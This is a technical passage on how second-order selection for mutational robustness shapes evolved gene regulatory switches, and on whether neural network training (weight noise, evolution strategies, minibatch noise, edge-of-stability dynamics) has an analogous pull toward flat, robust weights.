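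1. Divide the fitness range into 100 bins, and let $g(b)$ be an estimate of how many networks bin $b$ contains.
2. Start from any network. Cut a random edge, then add an edge with a random sign between a random pair of unconnected genes.
3. Compute the new network's fitness and move to it with probability $\min[1,\; g(b_{\text{old}})/g(b_{\text{new}})]$.
4. Otherwise stay at the current network and count it again.

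Suppose one bin contains a thousand times as many networks as another. The walk always accepts a move from the crowded bin to the sparse one, but accepts only one in a thousand proposed moves back. This cancels the difference in numbers, so the walk spends equal time in both bins. Within a bin, $g$ is the same for every network, so each is equally likely to be sampled. The sampler changes networks in the same way as the mutations in the evolutionary simulations, so it could otherwise favour robust networks. Counting the current network again after a rejected move prevents this, as it does for the walker on a neutral network that stays put after a harmful step.

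Nobody knows $g$ beforehand, but Wang and Landau showed in *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models* how to learn it during the walk. All values of $g$ start at 1. After every step, the program multiplies the $g$ of the current bin by a factor of $e \approx 2.72$, which makes the walk less likely to return there and more likely to reach rarely visited bins. Once the walk has visited all bins about equally often, the program resets the visit counts, replaces the factor by its square root (1.65, then 1.28, and so on) and continues. Wang and Landau stopped when the factor was within about $10^{-8}$ of 1, which takes 27 square roots.

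The walk doesn't sample evenly while $g$ is still changing. In *Multicanonical MCMC for Sampling Rare Events*, Iba, Saito and Kitajima (2013) therefore tune $g$ first, then fix it for a final run and take results only from that run. They also describe using the method on random matrices to sample events with probabilities as low as $10^{-200}$.

Kikuchi sampled networks in 48 independent runs, totalling $10^8$ sweeps of 120 proposed changes each. Saving one network every 20 sweeps gave 5 million networks, or about 50,000 per bin. Successive samples resemble each other, so they are not fully independent. The walk may also have missed some isolated groups of networks within a bin, even though it visited all bins equally. Its regular returns to low fitness make this less likely, because it can move around easily there and climb back up by a different route.

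### Two evolutionary simulations

Both of Kikuchi's evolutionary simulations start with 1,000 randomly wired networks. In each generation, 500 networks survive, and each leaves one copy with a single mutation.

In the first simulation, the 500 fittest networks survive. After 150 generations, the program traces the best network's ancestors back to the start. Kikuchi repeated this 48,000 times, each time getting a lineage that climbs from low to high fitness.

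A lineage evolving toward higher fitness may lack one-way switches merely because it started from networks without them. *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code* (2023) illustrates this problem by comparing sampled and evolved versions of the genetic code, the table that translates DNA into amino acids. The two differed substantially because the fitness landscape has several peaks, and the peak a population reached depended on its path. So a difference between evolved networks and the reference ensemble doesn't by itself show selection for robustness.

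Kikuchi's second simulation is meant to remove the effect of history. It gives each network the score

$$P = e^{0.4 f} \times r$$

where $r$ is a new random number between 0 and 1, and keeps the 500 networks with the highest scores. A network with a fitness of 0.9 can score up to 1.43 and one with a fitness of zero up to 1, so bad networks often survive a round. The population soon settles into a steady state, with fitness mostly between 0.85 and 0.94. Kikuchi ran this five times for a million generations each and saved 500 networks every 100 generations.

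### One-way switches dominate the sample but not the populations

In the reference ensemble, nearly all low-fitness networks are monostable. Toggles become more common as fitness rises. One-way switches appear last and eventually outnumber both toggles and monostable networks.

Evolved networks passed through the same sequence, but later. At the same fitness, more of them were monostable and far fewer were one-way switches. These differences were larger in the steady state than in the climbing lineages. One-way switches were rare across the steady-state populations' whole range of fitness. If the shortage of one-way switches were left over from the random starting networks, it should have faded over a million generations.

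However, the steady-state evidence covers only nine of the 100 fitness bins. Above a fitness of 0.94, where one-way switches are most dominant in the reference ensemble, the only comparison comes from the 150-generation lineages, which may still reflect their starting point.

### Counting essential edges

To find out why one-way switches were rare, Kikuchi counted essential edges (edges whose removal pushes fitness below 0.5) in networks with a fitness between 0.90 and 0.91. In the reference ensemble, monostable networks had the fewest essential edges, followed by toggles. Many one-way switches also had few, but some had many more, up to 109 of the 120 edges.

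In the steady-state populations, networks with any of the three behaviours had few essential edges. For monostable networks, the distribution of the number of essential edges was close to that in the reference ensemble, while for toggles it had shifted towards lower numbers. One-way switches changed the most, and only those with few essential edges remained.

A mutation in the simulations also adds an edge, which might rescue the network or damage it further. To check whether cutting edges alone is a good substitute for mutation, Kikuchi applied 1,000 random mutations to each of 10,000 sampled networks. The share of mutations that pushed fitness below 0.5 closely tracked the number of essential edges.

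A rough calculation shows how much fragility slows a network's spread in these simulations. Each survivor stays in the population unchanged and adds one mutant. If a share $q$ of mutations is harmless, each survivor therefore leaves $1+q$ working networks on average. A network with 109 essential edges has a $q$ of about 0.09 and leaves 1.09 working networks, while one with six essential edges leaves 1.95. Two networks of equal fitness are equally likely to survive selection, so the robust type grows relative to the fragile one by a factor of about 1.8 per generation, or more than 300 in ten generations.

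In the steady-state simulation, the most fragile switches could not maintain their numbers. Even if every other network in the population had zero fitness, one of these switches would survive each round with a probability of 65% and leave 0.65 × 1.09 = 0.71 working networks on average. Its descendants would die out, so these switches could appear only as short-lived mutants.

The effect is this strong because half of the population consists of new mutants in every generation. Population size times mutation rate, $NU$, is 500, about the level at which van Nimwegen and his colleagues saw the full effect in their RNA populations. Most organisms mutate far less often per generation, and Kikuchi expects the effect in nature to be weak unless conditions stay constant for a long time. But when Kaneko and Kikuchi ran a simulation in which only a tenth of the population was new in each generation,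 robustness increased almost as much.

### Two ways to build the same switch

Kikuchi then compared one-way switches from the two ends of the range: 42 with no essential edges, from the steady-state populations, and 20 with at least 96, from the reference ensemble.

| | 42 robust switches | 20 fragile switches |
|---|---|---|
| Essential edges | None | 96 to 109 |
| Input at which they turn on | Middle of the range | Close to 1 |
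| If the input may go below zero | All turn off | 12 turn off, 8 stay on at every input tested |
| Core motif | 39 have all four edges, 3 have three | None has all four, 1 has three |

The core motif consists of four activating edges, through which the input gene and the output gene each activate themselves and each other. In a random wiring, each position has a 3.75% chance of holding an activating edge, so only about two wirings in a million would contain all four. The motif's absence from the fragile switches is therefore unsurprising, but its presence in 39 of the 42 robust ones is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Common ancestry may explain some of those 39 cases, since the 42 networks came from at most five populations and related networks can inherit the same motif.

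The motif isn't a general sign of robustness either. Kikuchi looked at ten monostable networks and ten toggles that also had no essential edges, and none contained it.

The motif does not act as a switch by itself. Each of its two genes receives two activating edges, and the slope of $R$ is at most 0.5, so the feedback strength is at most 2 × 0.5 = 1. Bistability requires a feedback strength above 1. When Kikuchi simulated the motif alone with inputs from −10 to 10, it was not bistable, and its output changed by only about 0.4. The other edges in the network strengthen the feedback and move the turn-on point into the allowed range.

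They also provide backups. Kikuchi took one of the robust networks and deleted edges at random for as long as fitness stayed above 0.8, until no more could go. This was repeated to give seven stripped-down networks, which fell into three groups:

- In some, the whole motif remained.
- In others, the input gene had lost its self-activation, but it repressed a second gene that repressed it in return, which has the same effect.
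- In the rest, the edge from the output gene back to the input gene was missing, nothing replaced it, and the network was no longer bistable.

Among stripped-down networks from the other 41 robust switches, one per switch, 40 fell into these groups. In the remaining one, a loop of two activating edges replaced the output gene's self-activation.

Kikuchi found no simple motif in the fragile switches and concluded that they depend on many genes acting together. In the network with 109 essential edges, for example, deleting all 11 other edges at once still left a fitness of 0.867, but it also made 51 of the remaining 109 edges dispensable. Eleven deletions were therefore enough to produce a much less fragile version of the switch.

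### What breaks when a fragile switch breaks

Kikuchi also cut each of the 109 essential edges separately. The output then stayed either high or low throughout the original input range, so fitness fell sharply. Over a wider range, from −10 to 10, however, 62 of the damaged networks were still one-way switches, 23 were toggles, and only 24 had become monostable.

In 85 of 109 cases, the network could still hold two states, but the input that switched it on now lay outside the range from 0 to 1. The single unit had the same weakness at $w = 2.5$ and $b = 0.09$, where it kept its memory reliably but a tiny shift in threshold prevented it from turning on. The fragile switches turn on at inputs close to 1, so they too are close to the point where no input in the range can turn them on.

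The result therefore depends on the chosen input range in two ways. First, the range affects how switches are labelled. If the input could go below zero, all 42 robust switches would count as toggles. Second, the range affects which mutations are harmful. With a wider range, many of the 85 damaged networks would probably still respond to the input, so their missing edges would no longer count as essential.

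The robust switches show the opposite mismatch. In the third group of stripped-down networks, fitness stayed above 0.8 although the bistability was gone. Essential edges therefore measure whether a network stays fit, and a network can lose the behaviour while staying fit or keep the behaviour after its fitness drops. Fitness is the right measure for explaining the evolutionary result, because selection acts on it. But the essential edges don't show that the memory itself is fragile in the suppressed networks.

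The number of essential edges also depends on the fitness cutoff of 0.5. In most of the 42 robust switches, cutting the edge from the input gene to the output gene lowers fitness to about 0.5, and cutting the output gene's self-activation lowers it to about 0.7. With a cutoff of 0.6, most of these networks would have at least one essential edge, but they would still be far more robust than networks with 96 or more essential edges.

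### A delay, not a ban

In Kaneko and Kikuchi's earlier study, every high-scoring network had the disfavoured behaviour, but evolved networks still tended to withstand the loss of an edge better than sampled ones. They treated all bistable networks as one group, and counted an edge as essential if cutting it lowered fitness below 0.8. Among networks with a fitness of at least 0.99, the most common number of essential edges was 3 in evolved networks and 15 in the sampled reference ensemble. More than 2% of the evolved networks had no essential edges, compared with 0.4% of the sampled ones.

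In the reference ensemble, bistable networks began to appear at a fitness of about 0.5, and nearly all networks were bistable at a fitness close to 1. Fewer evolved networks were bistable at the same fitness. Kaneko and Kikuchi call this a delay, measured in fitness rather than generations. The delay also appeared when they excluded weak bistability by counting only networks whose two traces differed by more than 0.5.

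But the delay ended as fitness approached its maximum, where the evolved networks were bistable too. Second-order selection acts only among networks with the same fitness. If all the fittest networks share a behaviour, it can favour more robust versions of that behaviour but can't exclude it.

Kaneko and Kikuchi also continued evolution for a million generations while treating every fitness above 0.99 as exactly 0.99, so that further improvement brought no advantage. Essential edges became rarer still, with the most common number falling to 2 in some runs and 4 in others. About 4% of the networks had none. Since all the networks compared had the same fitness, robustness is the most natural explanation for this further decline.

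The structural cause of the robustness was less clear than in Kikuchi's later work. Small patterns such as self-activation and mutual activation were about equally common in evolved and sampled networks. The two groups differed most clearly in the number of routes from the input gene to the output gene. Only 0.1% of evolved networks had a single route, compared with 4% of sampled ones. But even among networks with similar numbers of routes, the evolved ones had fewer essential edges, so extra routes explain only part of the robustness.

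### Noise can favour the same switches

The earliest of these studies, *Emergence of cooperative bistability and robustness of gene regulatory networks* (Nagata and Kikuchi, 2020), sampled networks without simulating evolution. Its model had 32 genes and did not allow a gene to regulate itself or two genes to regulate each other, so the core motif was impossible. Even so, 4,524 of the 4,528 fittest networks were bistable. Nagata and Kikuchi argue that such high fitness needs a very sharp response, which genes with gradual responses can produce only by acting together.

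Of the bistable networks, 28% were toggles and 43% were one-way switches. The remaining 30% could not switch within the allowed range, because they had two attractors at zero input and two at full input. They scored well only because the fitness test reset all genes before each measurement. Kikuchi's 2024 fitness function avoids this problem by leaving the genes as they are when the input changes.

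The noise robustness mentioned earlier was a by-product of this bistability. When Nagata and Kikuchi switched the input on and off while adding random fluctuations of up to 0.3, every network that could follow the clean input could also follow the noisy one. Noise in the signals between genes also helped some networks that had been stuck in the wrong state. Fluctuations of up to 0.1 raised the number of networks that could follow the input from roughly 1,260 to 2,086. Larger fluctuations freed more of the stuck networks but caused some others to fail.

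Kikuchi's evolutionary simulations contain no such noise. If they did, ordinary selection might favour bistable networks because their output is steadier, while second-order selection worked against the fragile ones. Noise would also turn some one-way switches off after the input is gone. The existing runs cannot show which effect would be larger.

The 2020 sample supports the link between toggles and robustness in networks that had not evolved. Only 17 of the 4,528 networks kept a fitness of at least 0.9 no matter which single edge was removed. Of these, 13 were toggles (about 1% of all toggles) and four were one-way switches (about 0.2% of all one-way switches), although these numbers are small.

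### Would the result hold in other models?

All three studies are simulations from overlapping authors, with similar networks and tasks. Their agreement shows that the result holds across changes in network size, wiring rules and the definition of fitness, but it is weaker evidence than independent replications would be. Such replications may have to fill in missing details, as Amemiya and Sakata did when they reconstructed Kaneko's model. They had to choose five settings that the original paper left out, and they reproduced the main pattern, but their figures for representative networks differed from Kaneko's. Kikuchi has published the code and data for the 2024 study, which should make it easier to check.

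The environment is also constant in these simulations, and studies of changing environments disagree. In the simulations by Ikeda and colleagues, frequent changes favoured less robust genotypes. *The variability of evolvability* (2025) used another gene-network model and found that, across 15 pairs of environments, networks that evolved under changing conditions were generally more robust to mutation than those from constant ones. So the bias against fragile switches could be weaker or stronger in nature than in Kikuchi's model.

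Another limitation is that edges are either present or absent. An average gene has three incoming edges, so cutting one removes a third of its regulation. If edges had adjustable strengths, a mutation could weaken one by 1%, and a switch that turns on at an input of 0.95 might survive many such changes. Later changes could also move its turn-on point back towards the middle of the range before it failed. We therefore can't tell from essential-edge counts how these switches would respond to small, continuous changes like those made in neural network training. Kikuchi suggests using the same sampling method to study how neural networks learn, and that comparison would have to account for the size of each change.

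## Does gradient descent have anything that plays the role of mutation?

Gradient descent has no counterpart to mutation if its steps are very small and its gradients exact. Each update then depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, and that slope can be the same whether nearby weights work well or fail completely. There is also only one network, with no descendants that could fail. But ordinary training estimates gradients from random samples of data and takes steps of finite length, and both can make the outcome depend on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights.

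### Two weights, one function

A network with two weights is enough to compare these effects. Suppose it multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and training should make it output 1 when the input is 1. With half the squared error as the loss,

$$L = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2$$

Every pair of weights with $ab = 1$ has zero loss and computes the same function. These pairs form a curve, much like a neutral network of genotypes, but some pairs are more fragile than others. At $a = b = 1$, an error of 0.1 in $b$ changes the output by 0.1. At $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the same error changes it by 1. The curvature of the loss across the curve is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second.

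With infinitely small steps, $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant throughout training, so the endpoint depends only on the starting point. From $a = 1$, $b = 0$, training ends at $a = 1.27$, $b = 0.79$, where the curvature is 2.2. From $a = 10$, $b = 0$, it ends near $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$, where the curvature is 100. The network then stays where it is, whereas a large mutating population would shift along the curve towards the robust part.

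All the points on this curve are versions of one behaviour. But the loss is computed only on the training data, so two larger networks with equal loss can behave differently on new inputs. Anything that moves a network through a region of equal loss could therefore change its behaviour.

### Averaging over random weight changes

The closest substitute for mutation is random noise in the weights. Suppose each weight $\theta_i$ moves by $s\,\varepsilon_i$, where the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For small $s$, the loss becomes

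$$L(\theta + s\varepsilon) \approx L(\theta) + s\sum_i \varepsilon_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} + \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j H_{ij}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. Now average over the noise. The middle term disappears because each $\varepsilon_i$ averages to zero. In the last term, $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ averages to zero when $i$ and $j$ differ and to 1 when they are the same, so only the diagonal entries of $H$ remain:

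$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta + s\varepsilon)] \approx L(\theta) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, is the sum of those entries, which is the total curvature over all directions. It measures the average damage from a small random change, so a low trace is a reasonable counterpart of high mutational robustness.

A sharp minimum with a loss of 0 and a trace of 100 has an average loss under noise of $50s^2$, while a flat one with a loss of 0.01 and a trace of 10 has an average loss of $0.01 + 5s^2$. The two are equal when $s^2 = 0.01/45$, or $s \approx 0.015$. The sharp minimum is better when the noise is smaller than this (0.005 against 0.0105 at $s = 0.01$), and the flat one is better when it is larger (0.012 against 0.02 at $s = 0.02$). This is the same trade-off as in survival of the flattest, with noise size in place of mutation rate. If both minima had the same loss,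 the flatter one would be better at any noise size.

The formula holds only for small noise. In the two-weight network, the exact average on the zero-loss curve is $\frac{s^2}{2}(a^2+b^2) + \frac{s^4}{2}$, so the formula's error is below 1% at $s = 0.1$. The formula clearly fails for the abrupt collapse that Chen and colleagues found in language models.

Ordinary training doesn't add noise to the weights, but engineers can. *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated* (2025) does this to prepare networks for quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits and so changes them all slightly. Each step computes the gradient at the perturbed weights but applies the update to the original ones. If the noise averages to zero, the average update includes the term $-\frac{s^2}{2}\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$, which moves the weights towards flatter regions. In the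 two-weight network, this would move the weights along the curve until they were close to $a = b = 1$.

### When mutation amounts to gradient descent

The proof by Whitelam and colleagues seems to offer a more direct link, because it turns training by mutation into gradient descent. Their procedure adds a random number of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight, and accepts the change with probability $\min(1, e^{-\beta\,\Delta L})$, where $\Delta L$ is the change in loss and $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. As the mutations shrink, the weights follow

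$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\nabla L + \text{random noise}$$

If the procedure accepts only mutations that don't raise the loss, the speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is, but the direction is still the same as in gradient descent.

They tested this on a network with 90 weights that learned a sine wave. The average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed the path of gradient descent. The same was true of a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, averaged over 100 runs. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, single runs did not look much like the gradient path, and only their average matched it. Larger mutations break the correspondence, although the network can still learn.

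But the proof connects gradient descent with a form of evolution that has no second-order selection. Like the lone walker on a neutral network, Whitelam's network stays where it is after a rejected mutation, so robust weights gain no advantage. In the long run, it visits each setting of the weights in proportion to $e^{-\beta L(\theta)}$, which depends on the loss at that setting and not at neighbouring ones. A large region of good weights still gets more visits in total, but only because of its volume.

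*Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (Tkachenko, Mognetti and Maslov, 2025) compared evolution and gradient descent in simulated chemistry. The networks consist of molecules that bind in pairs, and the binding strengths serve as weights. The networks had to tell apart three mixtures of the same six input molecules in different amounts. In each round of evolution, the program mutated the binding strengths to make several variants and kept only the best one.

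Tkachenko and colleagues trained 20 networks with gradient descent and 20 with evolution on the same mixtures. The two groups performed nearly identically, with gradient descent slightly ahead, but no two networks had the same wiring. Five strong links appeared in most of the gradient-trained networks, while only two links were constant across the evolved ones. They compare this to sampling at a higher temperature, meaning that evolution explored a wider range of good solutions.

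That fits the noise term in Whitelam's equation, but the comparison covers performance and wiring, not tolerance to mutation, so it doesn't show which networks were more robust. Only one network survives each round, so robust and fragile lineages can't compete over many generations. Each of these chemical networks also has only one stable state for a given input, so none can be a switch.

### Evolution strategies

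Evolution strategies (ES) build weight noise into training. The method keeps one set of weights and makes $N$ noisy copies $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i$ in each round. It scores every copy and moves the original by a weighted average of the perturbations:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad Z_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

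$R_i$ is the reward, or score, of copy $i$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Some versions convert rewards to weightings differently. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) calls the network's weights a genotype and the perturbations mutations. However, the copies never reproduce, because the program discards them after each round.

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), Lehman, Chen and colleagues argue that ES favours robust weights because it improves the average reward of the whole cloud of copies. They first showed this on artificial landscapes with two weights. In one, the reward rises along a narrowing path. A method that estimated the slope from tiny changes followed the path to its end, but ES with a noise size of 0.12 stopped partway, where enough of its cloud still fitted on the path. In another, the reward rises towards a peak with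 a small hole of zero reward in the middle. With a noise size of 0.16, ES centred its cloud on the hole, so the copies did well on average even though the network at the centre earned nothing.

They then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, and compared ten networks from each of three methods. The first was ES with a noise size of 0.02. The second was a genetic algorithm, which mutated a population of 12,501 networks with a noise size of 0.00224 and kept the best 5% in each generation. The third was TRPO, a gradient-based method for learning from rewards. All 30 networks had a reward of about 6,000. The researchers perturbed each network 1,000 times and divided its median reward after perturbation by its original reward.

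At a noise size of 0.02, the ES networks kept significantly more of their reward than the others. But TRPO came second, and its networks were also significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even when the genetic algorithm's networks received only the mutations from their own training, which were nine times smaller. So the genetic algorithm, the method most like biological evolution, produced the most fragile networks. One possible reason is its harsh selection. If only the best 5% survive, a parent can succeed even when most of its offspring fail, as long as a few do very well.

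*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that ES and finite differences (estimating slopes from small test changes) become the same as the number of weights grows. It also doubts that ES could work if the noise were too large for ES to approximate the true gradient. Since the pull towards robustness depends on the noise size, it could be very weak in large networks if the noise has to be small.

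#### Language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies (ES) to fine-tune all the weights in language models that have billions of them. ES now gets results close to those of gradient-based methods. In *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), plain ES averaged 72.07% on school maths problems across five models, compared with 73.53% for an improved version and 73.26% for GRPO, a widely used gradient-based method.

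In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a model tolerates weight noise. They trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 7 billion weights, on small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic game, using 30 copies per round and a noise size of 0.001. At several points during training, they perturbed the model 300 times at each of several noise sizes. Noise hardly affected the model's average score before training, clearly lowered it after 100 rounds, and lowered it even more after 500 rounds.

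Training with weight noise therefore left the model less tolerant of weight noise on these tasks. This may be partly because the trained model had a higher score to lose. There was no gradient-trained model for comparison, so we can't tell whether gradient descent would have produced a more fragile model.

The update rule also shows why the pull towards robustness can be weak. During much of the Sudoku run, all 30 copies did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. In evolution, a parent whose offspring all fail dies out, but ES subtracts the mean reward, which cancels the average damage, so only differences between copies affect the update. The pull appears only if the copies on one side of the cloud are damaged less than those on the other. In the model Dailey and colleagues use to explain their results, the average damage is $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$ times the total curvature,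 as in the derivation above. That curvature is the same everywhere, so the model predicts no pull.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared ES directly with GRPO on Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights. After 100 rounds on the arithmetic game, ES scored 75.1% and GRPO 74.5%. But ES had moved the weights 87 times as far, a distance of 87.3 against 1.0. Most of this was aimless. If $d$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of rounds, a pure random walk would cover a distance of

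$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}} = 0.00075\sqrt{\frac{4\times10^9\times100}{30}} \approx 87$$

The researchers also tested models on the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions and found no significant drop in accuracy.

This resembles neutral drift in biology, where mutations accumulate because they don't affect fitness. *Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that language models can drift so far because pretraining leaves them in a broad region of low loss, where only a few directions matter for any one task.

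But the drift is neutral only for abilities that the reward measures. After training on four tasks in a row, the ES model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, however, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports that ES training damages earlier abilities. A behaviour that the reward does not measure could therefore disappear through drift, even without selection for robustness.

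### Noise from the training data

Most neural networks train on minibatches, small random samples of the data. The gradient from a minibatch differs from the full gradient, so the weights jitter as they move. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that this noise tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, that it varies with the current weights, and that large jolts may be more common than in ordinary bell-shaped noise. Mutations in Kikuchi's simulations, by contrast, were equally likely to hit any connection, whatever state the population was in.

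Minibatch noise can also stop, whereas mutation continues even when the entire population has perfect fitness. If a network fits every training example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, and so is every minibatch's. In the two-weight network, the noise would vanish as soon as training reached the zero-loss curve, whether the curvature there was 2 or 100.

Before the noise vanishes, it can influence where training goes. According to an approximation in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), minibatch training with step size $\eta$ behaves as if it were minimising

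$$L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g_B\|^2$$

where $g_B$ is the gradient from a random minibatch. The extra term is smallest where minibatch gradients fluctuate least. With full batches it is zero at every minimum, so the preference among minima disappears.

Label noise keeps the fluctuations going. Suppose the program adds a fresh random error of variance $v$ to the correct answers at every step, and each minibatch has $b$ examples. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient noise at a point that fits the clean data has covariance $\frac{v}{b}H$. The extra term then becomes

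$$\frac{\eta v}{4b}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$$

This is the penalty from random weight noise of size $s = \sqrt{\eta v/2b}$, which is about 0.022 for $\eta = 0.1$, $v = 0.1$ and $b = 10$. In the two-weight network, label noise would therefore push the weights along the curve towards $a = b = 1$.

However, this result holds only when all outputs have equally noisy labels. If some labels are noisier, the penalty falls mainly on the curvature associated with their outputs, and the total curvature can rise. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, four models tested on regression and classification tasks all reached sharper solutions as the label noise became more uneven. So minibatch training favours solutions with small gradient fluctuations, which are only sometimes flat minima.

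### Steps that are too long

Even with exact gradients, a finite step can overshoot. Take a single weight $x$ with loss $\frac12 S x^2$, where $S$ is the curvature. One step gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta S)\,x$$

If $S$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the factor is below −1, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other and lands further away each time. With $\eta = 0.01$ the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 190 the distance from the minimum shrinks by a tenth per step, and at 210 it grows by a tenth. In a network with many weights, the condition applies to the greatest curvature in any direction, which researchers call the sharpness.

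Overshooting can move a network to a flatter point. With $\eta = 0.025$, the threshold is 80. Suppose the two-weight network starts at $a = 10$, $b = 0.11$, where the curvature is 100. The error $ab - 1$ changes sign at every step and grows in size from 0.1 to about 16. These swings shrink $a$, and the curvature falls below 80. After about 20 steps the swings have nearly died out, and the network is close to $a = 7.2$, $b = 0.14$, where the curvature is about 51. It stays there, although flatter points exist on the curve.

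Larger networks usually behave differently, because their sharpness tends to rise as the loss falls. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) documented this rise and found that full-batch training reaches the threshold $2/\eta$ and then stays near it. In an example from *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024), an image classifier trained with $\eta = 0.01$ reached this threshold, a sharpness of 200, after about 2,900 steps. The loss then fluctuated from step to step but kept falling in the long run. So gradient descent first moves towards more fragile weights, and only the finite step size stops it.

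#### How training stays at the threshold

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the weights don't fly apart at the threshold. Let $x$ be the displacement in the sharpest direction and $y$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Near the threshold, they follow

$$x_{\text{new}} \approx -(1+\eta y)\,x, \qquad y_{\text{new}} \approx y + \eta\left(A - \frac{B x^2}{2}\right)$$

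where $A$ measures how strongly reducing the loss raises the sharpness, and $B$ is the squared slope of the sharpness. At first $x$ is small, so $y$ rises. Once $y$ is positive, the swings in $x$ grow. When $x^2$ exceeds $2A/B$, the sharpness starts to fall, and once it is below the threshold the swings shrink again. The cycle then repeats.

The swings lower the sharpness because they make the network sample the gradient on both sides of the valley. Cohen and colleagues averaged over them and obtained a smooth path, the central flow:

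$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla S\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2A}{B}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the swings. The second term has the same form as the pull from weight noise, with the sharpness in place of the total curvature. The swings therefore act like mutations in a single direction, or in a few directions if several reach the threshold together.

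But the amount of noise adjusts itself. When reducing the loss no longer raises the sharpness, $A$ is zero or negative, the swings die out, and the pull disappears. Training at the threshold therefore stops the network from becoming sharper but doesn't make it flatter. By contrast, second-order selection in a large population can keep increasing robustness after fitness stops improving.

The central flow was derived informally, though its predictions closely matched real training runs. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives it more systematically, though still without a rigorous proof, for losses that form a steep valley with a gently sloping floor. In the simplest example, the position $y$ along the valley is also its sharpness. The floor slopes down towards larger $y$, so sharpness increases as training moves along it. With $\eta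 = 0.3$, training stops at $y = 2/0.3 \approx 6.7$, although the loss would keep falling beyond that point.

*Edge Flow* (2026) also reproduces the initial overshoot and the fading swings, which the central flow averages out. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) derived the central flow and a more detailed model from a single function of two successive sets of weights, and extended both to Adam, one of the most common training algorithms. Cohen and colleagues had not explained the initial rise in sharpness. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) uses the same function to address why training moves to the threshold from arbitrary starting points.

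#### The worst direction and the average one

The threshold limits curvature only in the sharpest direction, while the average damage from random mutations depends on curvature in all directions. Suppose one minimum has a curvature of 300 in one direction and none in any other, and a second has a curvature of 150 in each of 1,000 directions. With $\eta = 0.01$, the threshold is 200, so training can settle in the second minimum but not the first. The second has 500 times the total curvature, so random weight noise does far more damage to it. Training with a large step size can therefore rule out a network that tolerates nearly all random changes and still settle on one that tolerates few.

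Training with minibatches lowers the sharpness at which training remains stable. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) shows that minibatch training can become unstable while the sharpness of the full loss is still below $2/\eta$. Instead, the average curvature of a minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient reaches this threshold. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a formula for the gap between the full-loss sharpness and the threshold, and this gap depends on the ratio of step size to batch size, $\eta/b$. Larger steps and smaller minibatches therefore both lead to flatter networks, and an experimenter can vary them much as a biologist varies the mutation rate.

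### Rescaling the weights

Rescaling a network's weights can change how flat the loss is around them without changing the function the network computes, as it does along the two-weight network's zero-loss curve. In 2017 Dinh and colleagues raised this as an objection to all claims that training favours flat minima.

Biology avoids this problem because the possible mutations determine which genotypes are neighbours. In training, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and its noise must set the distances. The extension of Whitelam's proof to unequal mutations shows that if weight $i$ has mutations of variance $\sigma_i^2$, its effective step size is $\beta\sigma_i^2/2$, so choosing the mutation sizes also sets the step sizes.

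Suppose we measure $a$ in units of 10 and $b$ in units of 0.1. The point $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ then becomes $(1, 1)$, with a curvature of 2. But gradient descent with step size $\eta$ in the new units is a different algorithm. In the old units, it moves $a$ with a step size of $100\eta$ and $b$ with a step size of $\eta/100$. Because the curvature and the steps change together, whether a particular training algorithm can settle at a particular point doesn't depend on the units. The objection refutes the claim that training favours flat functions in general, but not the claim that a given optimiser avoids certain settings of the weights.

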